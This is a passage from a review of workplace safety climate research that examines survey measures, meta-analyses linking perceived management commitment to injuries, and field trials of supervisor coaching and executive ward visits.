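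| Time, through the schedule | Is strict about safety when work falls behind; considers safety when setting production speed and schedules |
| Safety staff | Gives safety personnel the power they need |

On a strict count, three items concern resources. Including the two on schedules and the one on safety staff makes six. The safety staff item is about their authority, and no item measures whether there are enough of them. The other ten items cover matters such as inspections, reports, promotions and listening to workers.

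The supervisor questionnaire contains even less about resources. One item is about equipment, and another is about whether the supervisor spends time helping workers learn to spot problems. Four more cover what the supervisor does when workers are under pressure, behind schedule, tired or about to go home. None concerns money, which is reasonable because a supervisor rarely controls a budget.

A company could therefore give safety far too few resources and still get a good score. If workers gave top management a 1 on the three strict resource items and a 5 on the other thirteen, the average would be 4.25 out of 5.

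In practice, someone who gives a 1 on training money is unlikely to give a 5 on everything else, because the items are correlated. But they are less closely correlated than the questionnaire's alpha of 0.92 might suggest. If the average correlation between two items is r, then for k items

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 16 items, an alpha of 0.92 requires an average correlation of only about 0.42. Two items with that correlation share about 18 percent of their variance. Workers' views on money could therefore differ considerably from their views on, for example, inspections without making the questionnaire look unreliable. Zohar and Luria report only the overall scores, so their study does not show how well the resource items would have performed alone.

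### Is it only trust in management?

The halo effect is the tendency to rate a well-liked manager highly on everything. It would make the items correlate strongly with one another and produce a single general factor, just as a real judgment of management's priorities would. Factor analysis is based on these correlations, so researchers cannot use it to tell which one produced them.

Guldenmund thinks that much of the general factor is of this kind. In a critique first published in 2007, he compared the factors that different research teams had found. The factors' names varied widely. Among five of these studies, only O'Toole's had a largest factor called management's commitment to safety. In the other four, it was called confidence in the arrangements for safety, personal motivation for safety, communication and support, or motivation. Guldenmund concluded from the items' content that the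 dominant factors mostly reflected how the workforce felt about its management.

He agrees, then, that the dominant factors all concern management. But he objects that ordinary workers know little about what happens at the top of their company, and that people will nearly always give an opinion when asked. He cites a survey by Schuman and Presser in which Americans gave their views on a bill before Congress that hardly any of them had heard of. Their answers correlated with their opinion of the administration's economic record, so they had apparently based them on their general confidence in the government.

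Workers may answer some of the items about top management the same way. One item is whether top management "uses any available information to improve existing safety rules". A machine operator has little chance of knowing this and will probably answer according to whether management seems competent and decent. If most items worked this way, a company could raise its score by becoming better liked, without spending anything on safety. Guldenmund doubts that correlating such general impressions with accidents makes much sense.

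Item wording may add to the problem. Zohar and Luria left negatively worded items out of the supervisor questionnaire because workers were reluctant to answer them. All 32 items in the final questionnaires are favorable statements, so a worker who agrees with everything out of habit or caution will give management an excellent score.

One reply to Guldenmund is that the inspector in Zohar and Luria's study knew nothing of how workers felt about management, yet the audits still had a correlation of 0.46 with the workers' ratings. The ratings therefore reflect more than mood. The objection could still be partly right, because well-run companies may be both safer and better liked. Workers could then give accurate ratings without considering what management does about safety.

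Zohar and Luria have a better argument, based on a study Zohar published in 2002. If safety climate were just liking the supervisor, the supervisor's leadership style should predict it in much the same way everywhere. Zohar found that for most styles the relationship depended on how much priority the supervisor's own boss gave to safety, so supervisors with similar styles could have very different safety climates. Workers apparently distinguished how their supervisor led from how much safety mattered to him. The exception was highly transformational leadership, where the boss's priorities did not change the relationship.

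Guldenmund's objection is also weaker for direct supervisors, since workers watch them every day. Guldenmund accepts that workers then have more than general feeling to base their answers on. But familiarity does not remove the halo effect, and the results of He et al. show how closely safety climate scores follow workers' relationship with their supervisor.

The general factor probably reflects both workers' judgment of management's priorities and their general opinion of management. Their general opinion likely contributes more when they cannot see the decisions in question. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by adding a few items about management that are unrelated to safety, such as whether it sets pay fairly. If the safety items correlated no more strongly with one another than with the added items, the halo explanation would look much stronger.

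### Seven dimensions and one factor

Beus and colleagues restored other themes, sorting their pool of 133 items into seven dimensions: leader commitment, communication, training, coworkers' practices, equipment and housekeeping, workers' involvement, and rewards. They then compared three models of how people had answered. The first had a single factor, the second had seven correlated factors, and the third added a general factor above the seven to account for their correlations.

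The single-factor model fitted worst, scoring 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The other two fitted about equally well, scoring 0.76 each. Beus and colleagues chose the model with the general factor because it agreed with the theory of safety climate and explained why the seven dimensions were so closely related. After they reduced the questionnaire to 30 items, that model fitted well in further samples, including the combined mining and petrochemical workforces. The evidence is compatible with a general factor, but the initial comparison did not favor it over seven correlated dimensions.

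Across five samples, involvement and communication were consistently more closely tied to the general factor than leader commitment was. Beus and colleagues suggest that workers see open discussion and active participation as convincing evidence that their group values safety.

Another possible explanation is that the general factor is partly workers' opinion of their supervisor, who appears in 17 of the 30 items, including every item on leader commitment, communication and involvement. At the American petrochemical company, each of these three dimensions correlated at 0.93 with the overall score. The other four dimensions, which mention the supervisor in some items or none, correlated at 0.82 to 0.86. Leader commitment and communication correlated at 0.96 with each other, so they were almost indistinguishable.

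Even specialists had trouble separating leader commitment from the other dimensions. Beus and colleagues asked 11 safety researchers to assign each item to a dimension, and their answers matched the intended dimension 83 percent of the time. In many of the mismatches, the item was meant for another dimension, such as rewards or involvement, but a researcher chose leader commitment. Counting those answers as correct raises agreement to 93 percent. If almost any good practice can count as a sign of commitment, management commitment is the general factor partly by definition.

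### Which dimension predicts incidents best?

A dimension can account for much of the variation in workers' answers and still predict safety poorly. In O'Toole's study, as Guldenmund reports it, management's commitment was the largest of seven factors but was not significantly related to the safety outcome. Three smaller factors were, including how supervisors handled safety. Glendon and Litherland found six factors, none of which was significantly related to the percentage of safe behavior.

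The petrochemical company gave Beus and colleagues its records of incidents, including leaks, fires and injuries, for the six months before the survey and the six months after it. The table shows how each dimension correlated with the recorded incidents across 64 work groups. A negative correlation means that groups with better scores had fewer incidents or injuries.

| Dimension | Incidents before | Incidents after | Injuries after |
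|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and housekeeping | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Training | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Rewards | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Coworkers' practices | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Involvement | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Communication | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Leader commitment | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Overall score | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.25 |

Leader commitment was at or near the bottom in every column, so by this test it was not the core dimension. With 64 groups, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the exact order means little. The pooled studies of injuries also cover far more workers. But equipment and housekeeping had the strongest correlation in all three columns, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance.

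Equipment and training are also the dimensions most closely related to money and time. Their items cover whether employees get sufficient safety equipment and whether enough time is set aside for training. The correlations may not mean that workers' views of resources predict safety better than their views of their leaders' commitment. Some of the equipment items describe the hazards themselves, such as whether someone checks the machines for faults and whether unsafe conditions are promptly corrected, so they raise the same problem as older items about how dangerous the job is. Incidents may also change the answers, since a crew that has just had a leak has new evidence about the state of its equipment. The correlation for equipment was slightly stronger with incidents before the survey than with those after it.

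## Survey studies of safe behavior and injuries

At the petrochemical company, leader commitment was the weakest predictor of later injuries. But *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), which pooled studies comparing safety climate with workplace injuries, found that perceived management commitment predicted later injuries more reliably than any other dimension it could test. The two results may not conflict, because the company's figure is imprecise enough to be compatible with the pooled one.

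### How well commitment predicts injuries

Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. They also separated the climate of groups from the perceptions of individuals. They had enough data on later injuries only for groups, which could be crews, sites or whole companies. The one study of individuals that counted later injuries, by Hofmann and Morgeson, found a correlation of −0.28 among 49 people.

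The table shows how ratings of each dimension correlated with injuries after the survey, corrected for the imprecision of the questionnaires.

| Dimension | Correlation with later injuries | Credibility interval | Effect sizes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | −0.30 | −0.41 to −0.18 | 10 | 431 |
| Safety reporting | −0.30 | none | 3 | 139 |
| Management safety practices | −0.09 | −0.69 to 0.52 | 6 | 195 |
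| Safety behavior | −0.07 | −0.32 to 0.18 | 2 | 30 |
| Safety procedures | 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.56 | 4 | 96 |
| Safety communication | 0.19 | −0.21 to 0.60 | 4 | 96 |
| Overall climate | −0.24 | −0.65 to 0.18 | 11 | 448 |

Each effect size is the correlation from one sample. The credibility interval estimates how much the true correlation varies between settings, while a confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average correlation. The whole credibility interval for management commitment is below zero, so better ratings should go with fewer injuries in nearly all workplaces like those studied. Every other credibility interval in the table includes zero. Safety reporting has no interval because its three results varied less than they would by chance alone, but three results are too few to show that it predicts injuries equally well everywhere.

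Squaring −0.30 gives 0.09, so differences in perceived commitment account for about 9 percent of the variance in injuries between units. The rest comes from other factors, including the danger of the work and luck. Without the correction, the correlation is −0.27 and the share is about 7 percent, which is closer to what an employer could expect from an ordinary questionnaire.

Suppose an employer ranks 100 sites by perceived commitment. If ratings and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 30 of the 50 lower-rated sites would be in the worse half for injuries, compared with about 20 of the 50 higher-rated ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because many sites have no injuries and so real counts don't follow a bell curve. The ratings could help an employer decide which sites to inspect first, but they are a poor basis for judging any single site.

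Management safety practices had a much weaker correlation with injuries than management commitment did. The difference may come mostly from how the dimensions were labeled, so it isn't necessarily evidence against the theory that workers judge managers by what they do. Beus and colleagues sorted dimensions mainly by the names the original researchers had given them, and an item about correcting hazards quickly could belong under either name. The confidence intervals for the two uncorrected averages also overlap, at −0.37 to −0.18 for commitment and −0.35 to 0.19 for practices. The pooled figures don't separate items about money or time from the rest, so they can't show whether workers' views of spending predict injuries.

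Units that rated procedures and communication more highly had slightly more injuries afterward. This may be chance, since each figure is based on only 96 units, or it may be because dangerous work requires more procedures and more talk about safety.

### Do injuries lower the ratings?

Many researchers have compared safety climate with injuries that happened before the survey, yet described the injuries as a result of the climate. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (2025), a study of production workers in Tanzania, found that two dimensions predicted injuries after adjustment for experience and working hours: management's safety priority and ability, and its "safety justice", or how fairly it treats people involved in accidents. However, the injuries were from the year before the survey, so they may have affected the ratings. A worker who was blamed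 for burning his hand, for example, has good reason to rate management's fairness poorly in a later survey.

Beus and colleagues treat studies of past injuries as tests of how injuries affect safety climate. *Leading and lagging Process safety climate incident relationships at one year* (Payne, 2010) similarly argues that in chemical processing, climate should be both a leading indicator that warns of incidents and a lagging indicator that reflects past ones.

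In the pooled data, past injuries predicted a group's overall safety climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). Perceived management commitment, however, predicted later injuries better (−0.30) than past injuries predicted commitment (−0.22). That would be expected if perceived commitment helps prevent injuries, but the −0.22 figure comes from only six effect sizes and 120 units, and the confidence intervals overlap.

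Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found a larger difference in favor of the forward link, with correlations of −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for past ones. But Clarke combined studies of individuals with studies of groups. In Beus and colleagues' data, 32 of the 33 individual-level results concerned past injuries, and these had an average correlation of only −0.16. If Clarke's sample was similar, combining the two kinds of study could by itself have made the backward link look weaker.

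We would also expect correlations of similar size in both directions if neither climate nor injuries affected the other. For example, a cramped loading bay in a warehouse might injure several people every year and also lead workers to rate management poorly. A survey in any year would then find poor ratings, with many injuries before and after it, even if the ratings had no effect on how anyone worked.

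Items about how dangerous the job is would make such a correlation larger. At the group level, ratings of job danger correlated at −0.47 with past injuries, though this comes from only 28 units. Among individuals, items on personal attitudes to safety had a weaker correlation with past injuries than climate as a whole did (−0.09 against −0.16), which fits Clarke's finding that attitude items make a questionnaire less predictive. Neither kind of item can have much affected the results of studies that measured climate before injuries, because on average only 4 percent of the items in those studies fell outside the definition of safety climate.

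The longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the weaker the correlation between injuries and overall climate. The length of the count explained 39 percent of the variance among the effect sizes. This is some evidence that climate itself matters, because if a permanent hazard like the loading bay produced the correlation, it should not weaken after a year. If anything, a longer count should strengthen the correlation, since the number of injuries in a few months depends heavily on luck. However, the pattern comes from only 11 effect sizes, and from comparing different workplaces rather than following the same ones.

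The link between safety climate and later injuries weakened with time, which also limits how long an employer can rely on a survey. The studies counted later injuries for nine months on average, and Beus and colleagues leave open whether a survey stops being informative after six months, a year or longer. The link between past injuries and climate did not weaken with time, perhaps because people remember a serious injury for years.

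Neal and Griffin's 2006 study in an Australian hospital went further by measuring change. They surveyed staff twice and compared the answers with accidents over five years. In groups with better safety climates at the first survey, members' motivation to work safely later increased. More motivated members later reported safer behavior, and groups whose behavior improved had fewer accidents afterward. An unchanging hazard could not easily explain these improvements. But staff rated their own climate, motivation and behavior, and something else that changed, such as a new ward manager, could have affected all three.

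### Safe behavior

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled 90 studies of safe behavior, accidents and injuries. Among individuals, safety climate had a corrected correlation of 0.49 with safe behavior but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. Here are their results for the main dimensions:

| Dimension | Safe behavior (individuals) | Accidents and injuries (individuals) | Accidents and injuries (groups) |
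|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | 0.40 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Selection, training and rewards | 0.42 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| Safety systems | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Supervisor support | 0.38 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Overall climate | 0.49 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

Management commitment correlated with behavior about as strongly as the other three dimensions did. At the group level, it predicted accidents less strongly than training and safety systems did, but each dimension's group result for accidents comes from only three effect sizes, so the order could easily change with more data.

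These figures also cannot confirm the −0.30 that Beus and colleagues found, because Christian and colleagues defined "management commitment" more broadly. They combined managers' safety values, practices and communication, and included perceived organizational support, which is not specifically about safety. They also combined past and later injuries.

One reason why climate has a weaker link with injuries than with behavior is that it affects injuries only indirectly. Christian and colleagues tested a model in which a good climate improves workers' knowledge and motivation, these improve behavior, and safer behavior reduces accidents. In the model the effect of climate on behavior was 0.33 and that of behavior on accidents was −0.31, so the effect of climate on accidents was

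0.33 × (−0.31) ≈ −0.10

Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, however, so the model assumes the order of events more than it tests it.

Another reason is that injuries are rare. A worker with a 5 percent chance of injury each year will probably not be injured in a given year, whatever the climate. In a group of 200 workers, the difference between 10 injuries and 20 is much more informative. This may explain why the correlations with accidents are stronger for groups than for individuals, although members of a group may also influence one another.

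Climate had a stronger link with safety participation than with safety compliance (0.59 against 0.48 for individuals, and 0.59 against 0.40 for groups). Clarke's meta-analysis had found the same pattern. The pattern is plausible because a company can enforce rules on goggles even where the climate is poor, but it can't easily force workers to raise concerns. However, the estimates of Christian and colleagues are too imprecise to rule out chance.

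Work pressure correlated at −0.14 with individuals' safe behavior and at only 0.07 with their accidents and injuries. Among groups, its correlation with behavior was −0.35, though this came from just three effect sizes. Members of a group face the same deadlines, so averaging their answers may remove differences in how they cope with pressure and better measure how much pressure management applies.

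*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples and found that a supportive environment explained safety outcomes more consistently across industries than any other job resource. But it counted leadership and social support as part of that environment along with safety climate, so the result is weak evidence about management commitment in particular.

Some researchers have found that top management matters less than the correlations for "management" suggest. In studies of manufacturing work groups in Quebec in the 1990s, Simard and Marchand found that top management's commitment added little to the prediction of safe conduct once they accounted for supervisors. This fits Zohar and Luria's view that top management works through supervisors. If it does, it may still be important, since it chooses the supervisors and sets their targets. The pooled data don't settle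 which level matters more. Among groups, management commitment correlated more strongly with accidents than supervisor support did (−0.36 against −0.24), but the confidence intervals overlap.

### When one person rates both climate and behavior

In many surveys, the same person answers the questions about climate and behavior. A worker who is angry with her employer may give low marks to both, and one who wants to seem consistent may give high marks to both. Either tendency would produce a correlation even if climate had no effect on how people work, a problem researchers call same-source bias.

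*The mediating role of safety behavior in the relationship between safety climate, and safety outcomes in Pakistan* (Nisar, Mohd Saat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 187 sanitation workers, using one questionnaire to measure climate, behavior and outcomes, and no injury records. Climate had a coefficient of 0.62 for outcomes, a far stronger link than in the pooled studies of injuries. When the dimensions of climate were entered together, management commitment had the smallest coefficient (0.17), compared with 0.25 for the work environment and 0.36 for communication, learning and trust.

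Nisar and colleagues checked for bias by testing whether a single factor explained at least half of the variance in all the answers. It did not. This is a weak check because a bias could explain much less than half of the variance and still inflate every correlation.

Asking about safety climate and behavior at different times makes it less likely that a passing bad mood explains a link between them, though a lasting dislike of the employer still could. Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, asked 278 construction workers in Italy about safety climate before a 16-hour training course and about their behavior after it. Workers who reported a better climate also perceived risks more keenly and knew more about safety, and both were associated with safer behavior after the course. However, the workers answered the second questionnaire immediately after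 the course, before they had much chance to apply what they had learned.

A better solution is to have someone else record the behavior. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, did this at a packaging plant with 540 employees. The plant trained 48 workers to watch their own work areas for 10 to 20 minutes a day, using a checklist. These observers marked a behavior as safe only if everyone in the group was doing it safely. Cooper and Phillips surveyed the workforce twice, a year apart, and compared each department's climate ratings with its percentage of safe behavior.

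Ratings of management's actions had correlations of 0.81 and 0.86 with observed behavior in the two surveys. The perceived importance of safety training had higher correlations, 0.91 and 0.94, and the best combination of predictors Cooper and Phillips found included training but not management's actions. This is weak evidence that training matters more, because they chose among seven closely related predictors with data from only six departments.

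The six departments included both offices and production areas. In the first survey, the average safe-behavior score was 78 percent in the production offices and laboratory but 27 percent in casting. Office staff face fewer hazards and may also think better of management, so the correlations could partly reflect the difference between office and factory work. Using observers avoids same-source bias but doesn't address this problem. In Zohar and Luria's much larger study, the correlation between observed behavior and ratings of the supervisor was only 0.38.

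Changes in climate at the packaging plant had a correlation of 0.56 with changes in behavior, but with only six departments this could easily be due to chance. Employees also kept revising the checklists as behaviors became routine, so the percentages from the two years are not strictly comparable.

Christian and colleagues looked for same-source bias across studies. If it were a serious problem, climate should have a stronger correlation with what workers report about themselves than with independent records. They found the opposite for accidents and injuries:

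| | Reported by workers | Medical or official records |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Groups | −0.21 | −0.42 |

They concluded that the bias may not be a major concern in safety research. This is fairly reassuring for injuries, although the group figure for workers' own reports comes from only two samples. Mood is also less likely to affect whether workers remember breaking a wrist than how carefully they think they work.

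The evidence on behavior is thinner. At the individual level, 30 of the 31 effect sizes relied on workers' own reports. The exception appears to be the packaging plant, which Christian and colleagues list as an individual-level result for 540 people, although Cooper and Phillips calculated their correlations from six departmental averages. Leaving it out lowers the overall correlation between climate and behavior only from 0.49 to 0.47, but then no independent measure of individual behavior remains to test for bias. At the group level, the correlation averaged 0.69 in three results from records or observers and 0.59 in five from workers' own reports, which again gives no sign that self-reports inflate it.

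### Injuries that workers do not report

Official injury records have a different weakness because employees don't report every injury. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which suggested that employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported. Some fear discipline, and others don't want to lose a bonus for an injury-free month.

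Underreporting distorts comparisons between workplaces when the share of unreported injuries varies, and people are probably least willing to report injuries where the safety climate is poor. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, tested this by comparing the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from an insurance program that covered them all. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of reportable injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 percent for those with a good climate.

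At those rates, a contractor with a poor safety climate records 19 of every 100 injuries, and one with a good climate records 53. The first could have almost three times as many injuries as the second and still record fewer. Studies that rely on injury logs will therefore tend to underestimate how much climate matters, and an employer who judges sites by their logs may reward the less safe ones.

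In the pooled data, units with better ratings for safety reporting recorded fewer injuries, even though units where people are willing to report should record a larger share of their injuries. Fewer injuries may really have happened there, perhaps because people also reported hazards before they caused injuries.

Insurance claims partly solve the problem of underreporting, since an injured worker who needs expensive treatment has a reason to file one. Observing behavior avoids the problem but doesn't show how many injuries the behavior prevents. Researchers can also study only severe injuries, which are harder to conceal, but then they have few cases. Of the 11 effect sizes for overall climate and later injuries, only two came from studies limited to injuries serious enough for official reporting. These two studies covered 50 units and had an average uncorrected correlation of −0.08, with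 a confidence interval of −0.35 to 0.19. The other nine also counted minor injuries, and their average was −0.24. The evidence that climate predicts later injuries therefore comes mostly from studies in which the majority of cases were probably cuts, slips and sprains.

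## Field experiments that changed what managers do

Surveys show that workers who see management as committed tend to work more safely, but they don't show what would happen if managers behaved differently. To find out, researchers have changed how some managers act and then measured what their workers perceive and do. In most of these trials, researchers coached supervisors to talk about safety more often, with fairly encouraging results. In another, hospital executives visited the wards, and nurses' opinions became slightly worse.

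### Coaching supervisors to talk about safety

In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) gave weekly feedback to the supervisors of 18 work groups in a metal-processing plant and used 18 other groups as controls. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest exchange with their supervisor, and each supervisor learned how often these exchanges were about safety. The supervisors' section managers received the same figures and used them to stress that safety had priority. The share of exchanges about safety rose from 9 percent to an average of 58 percent. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores improved, while the control groups did not change.

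Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tried a similar method in three more plants, without control groups. They measured for two months, gave feedback every two weeks for three months, and continued measuring for another four months. Workers reported their exchanges on short forms, and trained observers recorded unsafe behavior.

| Workplace | Workers and supervisors | Exchanges about safety, before and after | Unsafe behavior, before and after |
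|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery: refining | 121 and 13 in both sections together | 35% → 70% | 20% → near zero |
| Oil refinery: canning and distribution | (as above) | 25% → 65% | 30% → near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 248 and 23 | 54% → 68% | 16% → near zero |
| Milk products | 187 and 13 | 15% → nearly 50% | fell to nearly 30% |

These are large changes, but without controls it is hard to know how much of the change the feedback caused. At the bakery, for example, a multinational corporation known for its emphasis on safety had recently become the majority shareholder and was already pushing for improvement. Zohar and Luria also report correlations of −0.57 to −0.91 between safety talk and unsafe behavior over time. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same months will be strongly correlated, even if neither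 affects the other.

At the refinery, supervisors continued to talk more about safety after the feedback stopped. In the refining section, the share of exchanges about safety was 50 percent at the end of the three months and about 70 percent four months later. Zohar and Luria take this as a sign that senior managers, who had received summaries throughout, now expected more of their supervisors. If so, the trial changed how several levels of management behaved at once, and it can't show which level workers responded to.

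The least successful result was at the milk plant, where workers often jammed open doors that should have stayed shut. Closing one meant stopping a cart or forklift twice, and the rate of door jamming was still 40 percent at the end. Supervisors' attention seems to have had the least effect where working safely took the most time. Automatic doors would have cost money but might have worked better.

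In a 2010 study, Pete Kines and colleagues tested the method on Danish construction sites. The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, summarizes the study in *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen*. The study covered seven foremen and five work gangs. Four of the foremen, who were in charge of two of the gangs, had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, while the other three foremen and their gangs served as controls. The researchers then followed the gangs for another 16 weeks.

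Before the coaching, workers reported that safety came up in only 6 to 16 percent of their exchanges with foremen. This share increased by a factor of 4.6 in the two coached gangs combined, though the increase was statistically significant in only one of them alone. Site inspections found that the share of correct observations improved by 7 and 12 percent in the coached gangs, with no significant trend in the control gangs. Railings and coverings improved most, by 84 percent. A foreman who starts talking about railings probably also has someone put them up, which takes labor and materials, so the coaching may have changed how foremen used resources as well as what they said.

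### Did workers' perceptions change too?

According to Zohar's theory, a change in managers' conduct should change workers' perceptions, and this should change their behavior. The Danish study found little evidence that perceptions changed. Of the seven dimensions of safety climate on its questionnaire, only attention to safety improved, and only in one of the two coached gangs. Even if nothing had changed, 14 comparisons at the usual significance level would show at least one improvement about 30 percent of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. Yet both sites became safer. The workers may have put up railings because the foreman told them to, without changing their minds about his priorities. But with only 105 completed questionnaires, the study could easily have missed a modest change in climate.

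The best evidence for the middle step comes from Zohar and Polachek's trial at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. The researchers used a random number generator to assign 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. One supervisor refused to take part because he was about to retire, so they moved his team to the control group and replaced it with a randomly chosen one, a small departure from the original assignment.

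Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their latest exchange. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, in which he saw his results and set himself goals. Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before and after this 12-week program. Two outside consultants audited each team's control of hazards without knowing which group the team was in.

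| | Feedback: before | Feedback: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in exchanges (1–3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in exchanges (1–3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Safe behavior, self-reported (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
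| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

Safety climate improved by 0.61 points in the feedback group and 0.10 in the control group. The difference of 0.51 is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a lot for two short meetings per supervisor. Self-reported behavior improved by only 0.21 points more in the feedback group than in the control group. The audit scores are reassuring because they don't depend on what workers think of their supervisor.

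However, the trial doesn't fully separate conduct from perception. Zohar and Polachek measured what supervisors said by asking workers to rate statements, including one that the supervisor "made me feel that he cares about my safety". That is close to a safety climate item, so when both scores rise, part of the link may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. There is also an error somewhere in the published figures, because one group's average rating for teamwork messages is given as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1.

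It's also unclear whether workers responded only to what their supervisors said. The supervisors who received feedback put much less emphasis on speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload. These supervisors may have given their teams more time, in which case workers saw them give up something for safety. Zohar and Polachek did not compare the teams' output, so we can't tell.

Supervisors in the earlier trials had to sacrifice little. Zohar and Luria gave senior managers productivity data as evidence that the new practices did not reduce output, and EU-OSHA reports that the Danish foremen talked about production and quality as much as before. Coaching still improved safety climate in the metal-processing plant, which suggests that ordinary conversation can change workers' perceptions even when the supervisor sacrifices little, at least if the conversation is frequent and the supervisor's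 own boss supports it.

People who know that researchers are studying them may also behave differently. In the randomized trial, all 26 supervisors attended the opening meeting, and the students phoned workers in both groups. Zohar and Polachek think this contact explains why self-reported behavior improved even in the control group. Comparing the groups removes much of this problem, but supervisors in only one group knew they would soon see their own scores, which may have made them try harder.

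We also know little about how long the effects last. Zohar and Polachek planned to return after a year but couldn't because the company changed owners. The four months of follow-up in the three plants and on the Danish sites are long enough to rule out a brief burst of enthusiasm, but not to show that supervisors keep up the habit through a difficult year.

All four trials dealt with direct supervisors, whom workers see every day. In a study in Canadian health care, leaders took a one-day course on leadership and safety. Employees then reported better safety leadership than a control group did, according to Schwatka et al. (2019). But a trial of executives is needed to learn whether top management can change perceptions in the same way.

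### Executives on the wards

Tucker and Singer (2013) carried out such a trial in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. Many American and British hospitals had adopted programs in which senior managers visit the wards to ask staff about problems, but the evidence for these programs was mixed. In one earlier study of seven hospitals, only two kept the program going for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but results for the other five were never reported.

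Tucker and Singer randomly selected 92 American hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month program, leaving 68 as controls. Four of the 24 dropped out because they closed, were sold or lost senior managers, and 20 of the controls did not complete the final survey. The main analysis covered work areas such as intensive care units and emergency departments, 56 with the program and 138 without it.

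In each area, executives such as the chief executive and chief nursing officer were to spend between 30 minutes and two hours watching staff at work. They also held meetings where staff could raise safety concerns. The executives and the area's manager then chose which problems to address, assigned responsibility for them and told staff what had changed. Most areas went through these steps once. On average, an area received 3.4 visits, identified 19 problems and acted on 11.

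The outcome was how strongly nurses agreed, on a five-point scale, that quality and safety performance were improving. This is related to perceived commitment but distinct from it, since a nurse could think that managers care a great deal but are making no progress. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in areas with the program, a raw decline that was not statistically significant, and stayed at 3.8 in the control areas. After adjustment for factors such as hospital size and whether the area had started with very low ratings, the program was associated with a decline of 0.17 points relative to the controls. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost zero.

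The averages are also noisy. About 1,100 nurses answered the first survey and 900 the second, or at most five or six per area. The trial is therefore good evidence that the program did not produce a large average improvement, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

Tucker and Singer suspect that executives raised expectations by asking staff about problems and then disappointed them by not dealing with enough of those problems. In one emergency department, the manager used an entire meeting to have staff rank their problems, and the department solved none of them. In one of the units that improved most, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people to work in, and management moved it to a larger room.

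Chance may explain part of the contrast between these cases. The five areas that improved most had started with an average rating of 3.3, and the five that declined most had started at 4.1. When each average comes from a handful of nurses, unusually low and high scores tend to move back toward the middle even without any real change.

The statistical evidence that follow-up matters is mixed. Nurses' ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of problems had a senior manager responsible for seeing them solved. The coefficient is 0.79, and the share seems to run from 0 to 1, so 0.79 would be the difference between giving senior managers none of the problems and giving them all. An increase of one standard deviation, or 23 percentage points, would then go with a gain of about 0.18, roughly the size of the average decline. Tucker and Singer interpret 0.79 as the gain from an increase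 of one standard deviation, which is probably a mistake.

More importantly, the researchers did not randomly assign responsibility to executives, and hospitals where executives take on problems may be better run in other ways. After accounting for executive responsibility, the share of problems the area acted on had no clear association with nurses' ratings (coefficient 0.12, standard error 0.33). So the randomized comparison shows that the visits did not help on average, but the evidence that they help when managers make sure problems are solved is only correlational.

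Among 24 areas that had scored their problems by seriousness and difficulty, ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones. Solving the most serious problems made no detectable difference. Staff may care about seeing a quick response, even to a small problem, but this evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 24 areas in eight hospitals.

### What the trials can say about time and money

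In the hospital trial, executives' visits to the wards did not improve workers' opinion of management's commitment. They should have if workers judge commitment by what managers give up, because an executive's time is valuable. The trial is the closest available test of whether managers' time works as a signal by itself, but the executives also asked for complaints. Such a program could improve nurses' view of management's commitment while also reminding them how much was wrong. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to compare visits with and without a request for complaints.

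There were also only three or four visits in 18 months, which would be easy to miss, especially for someone on the night shift. Tucker and Singer mention an earlier study in which a similar program improved perceptions only among staff who had taken part in a visit. Their own survey went to a random sample of frontline workers.

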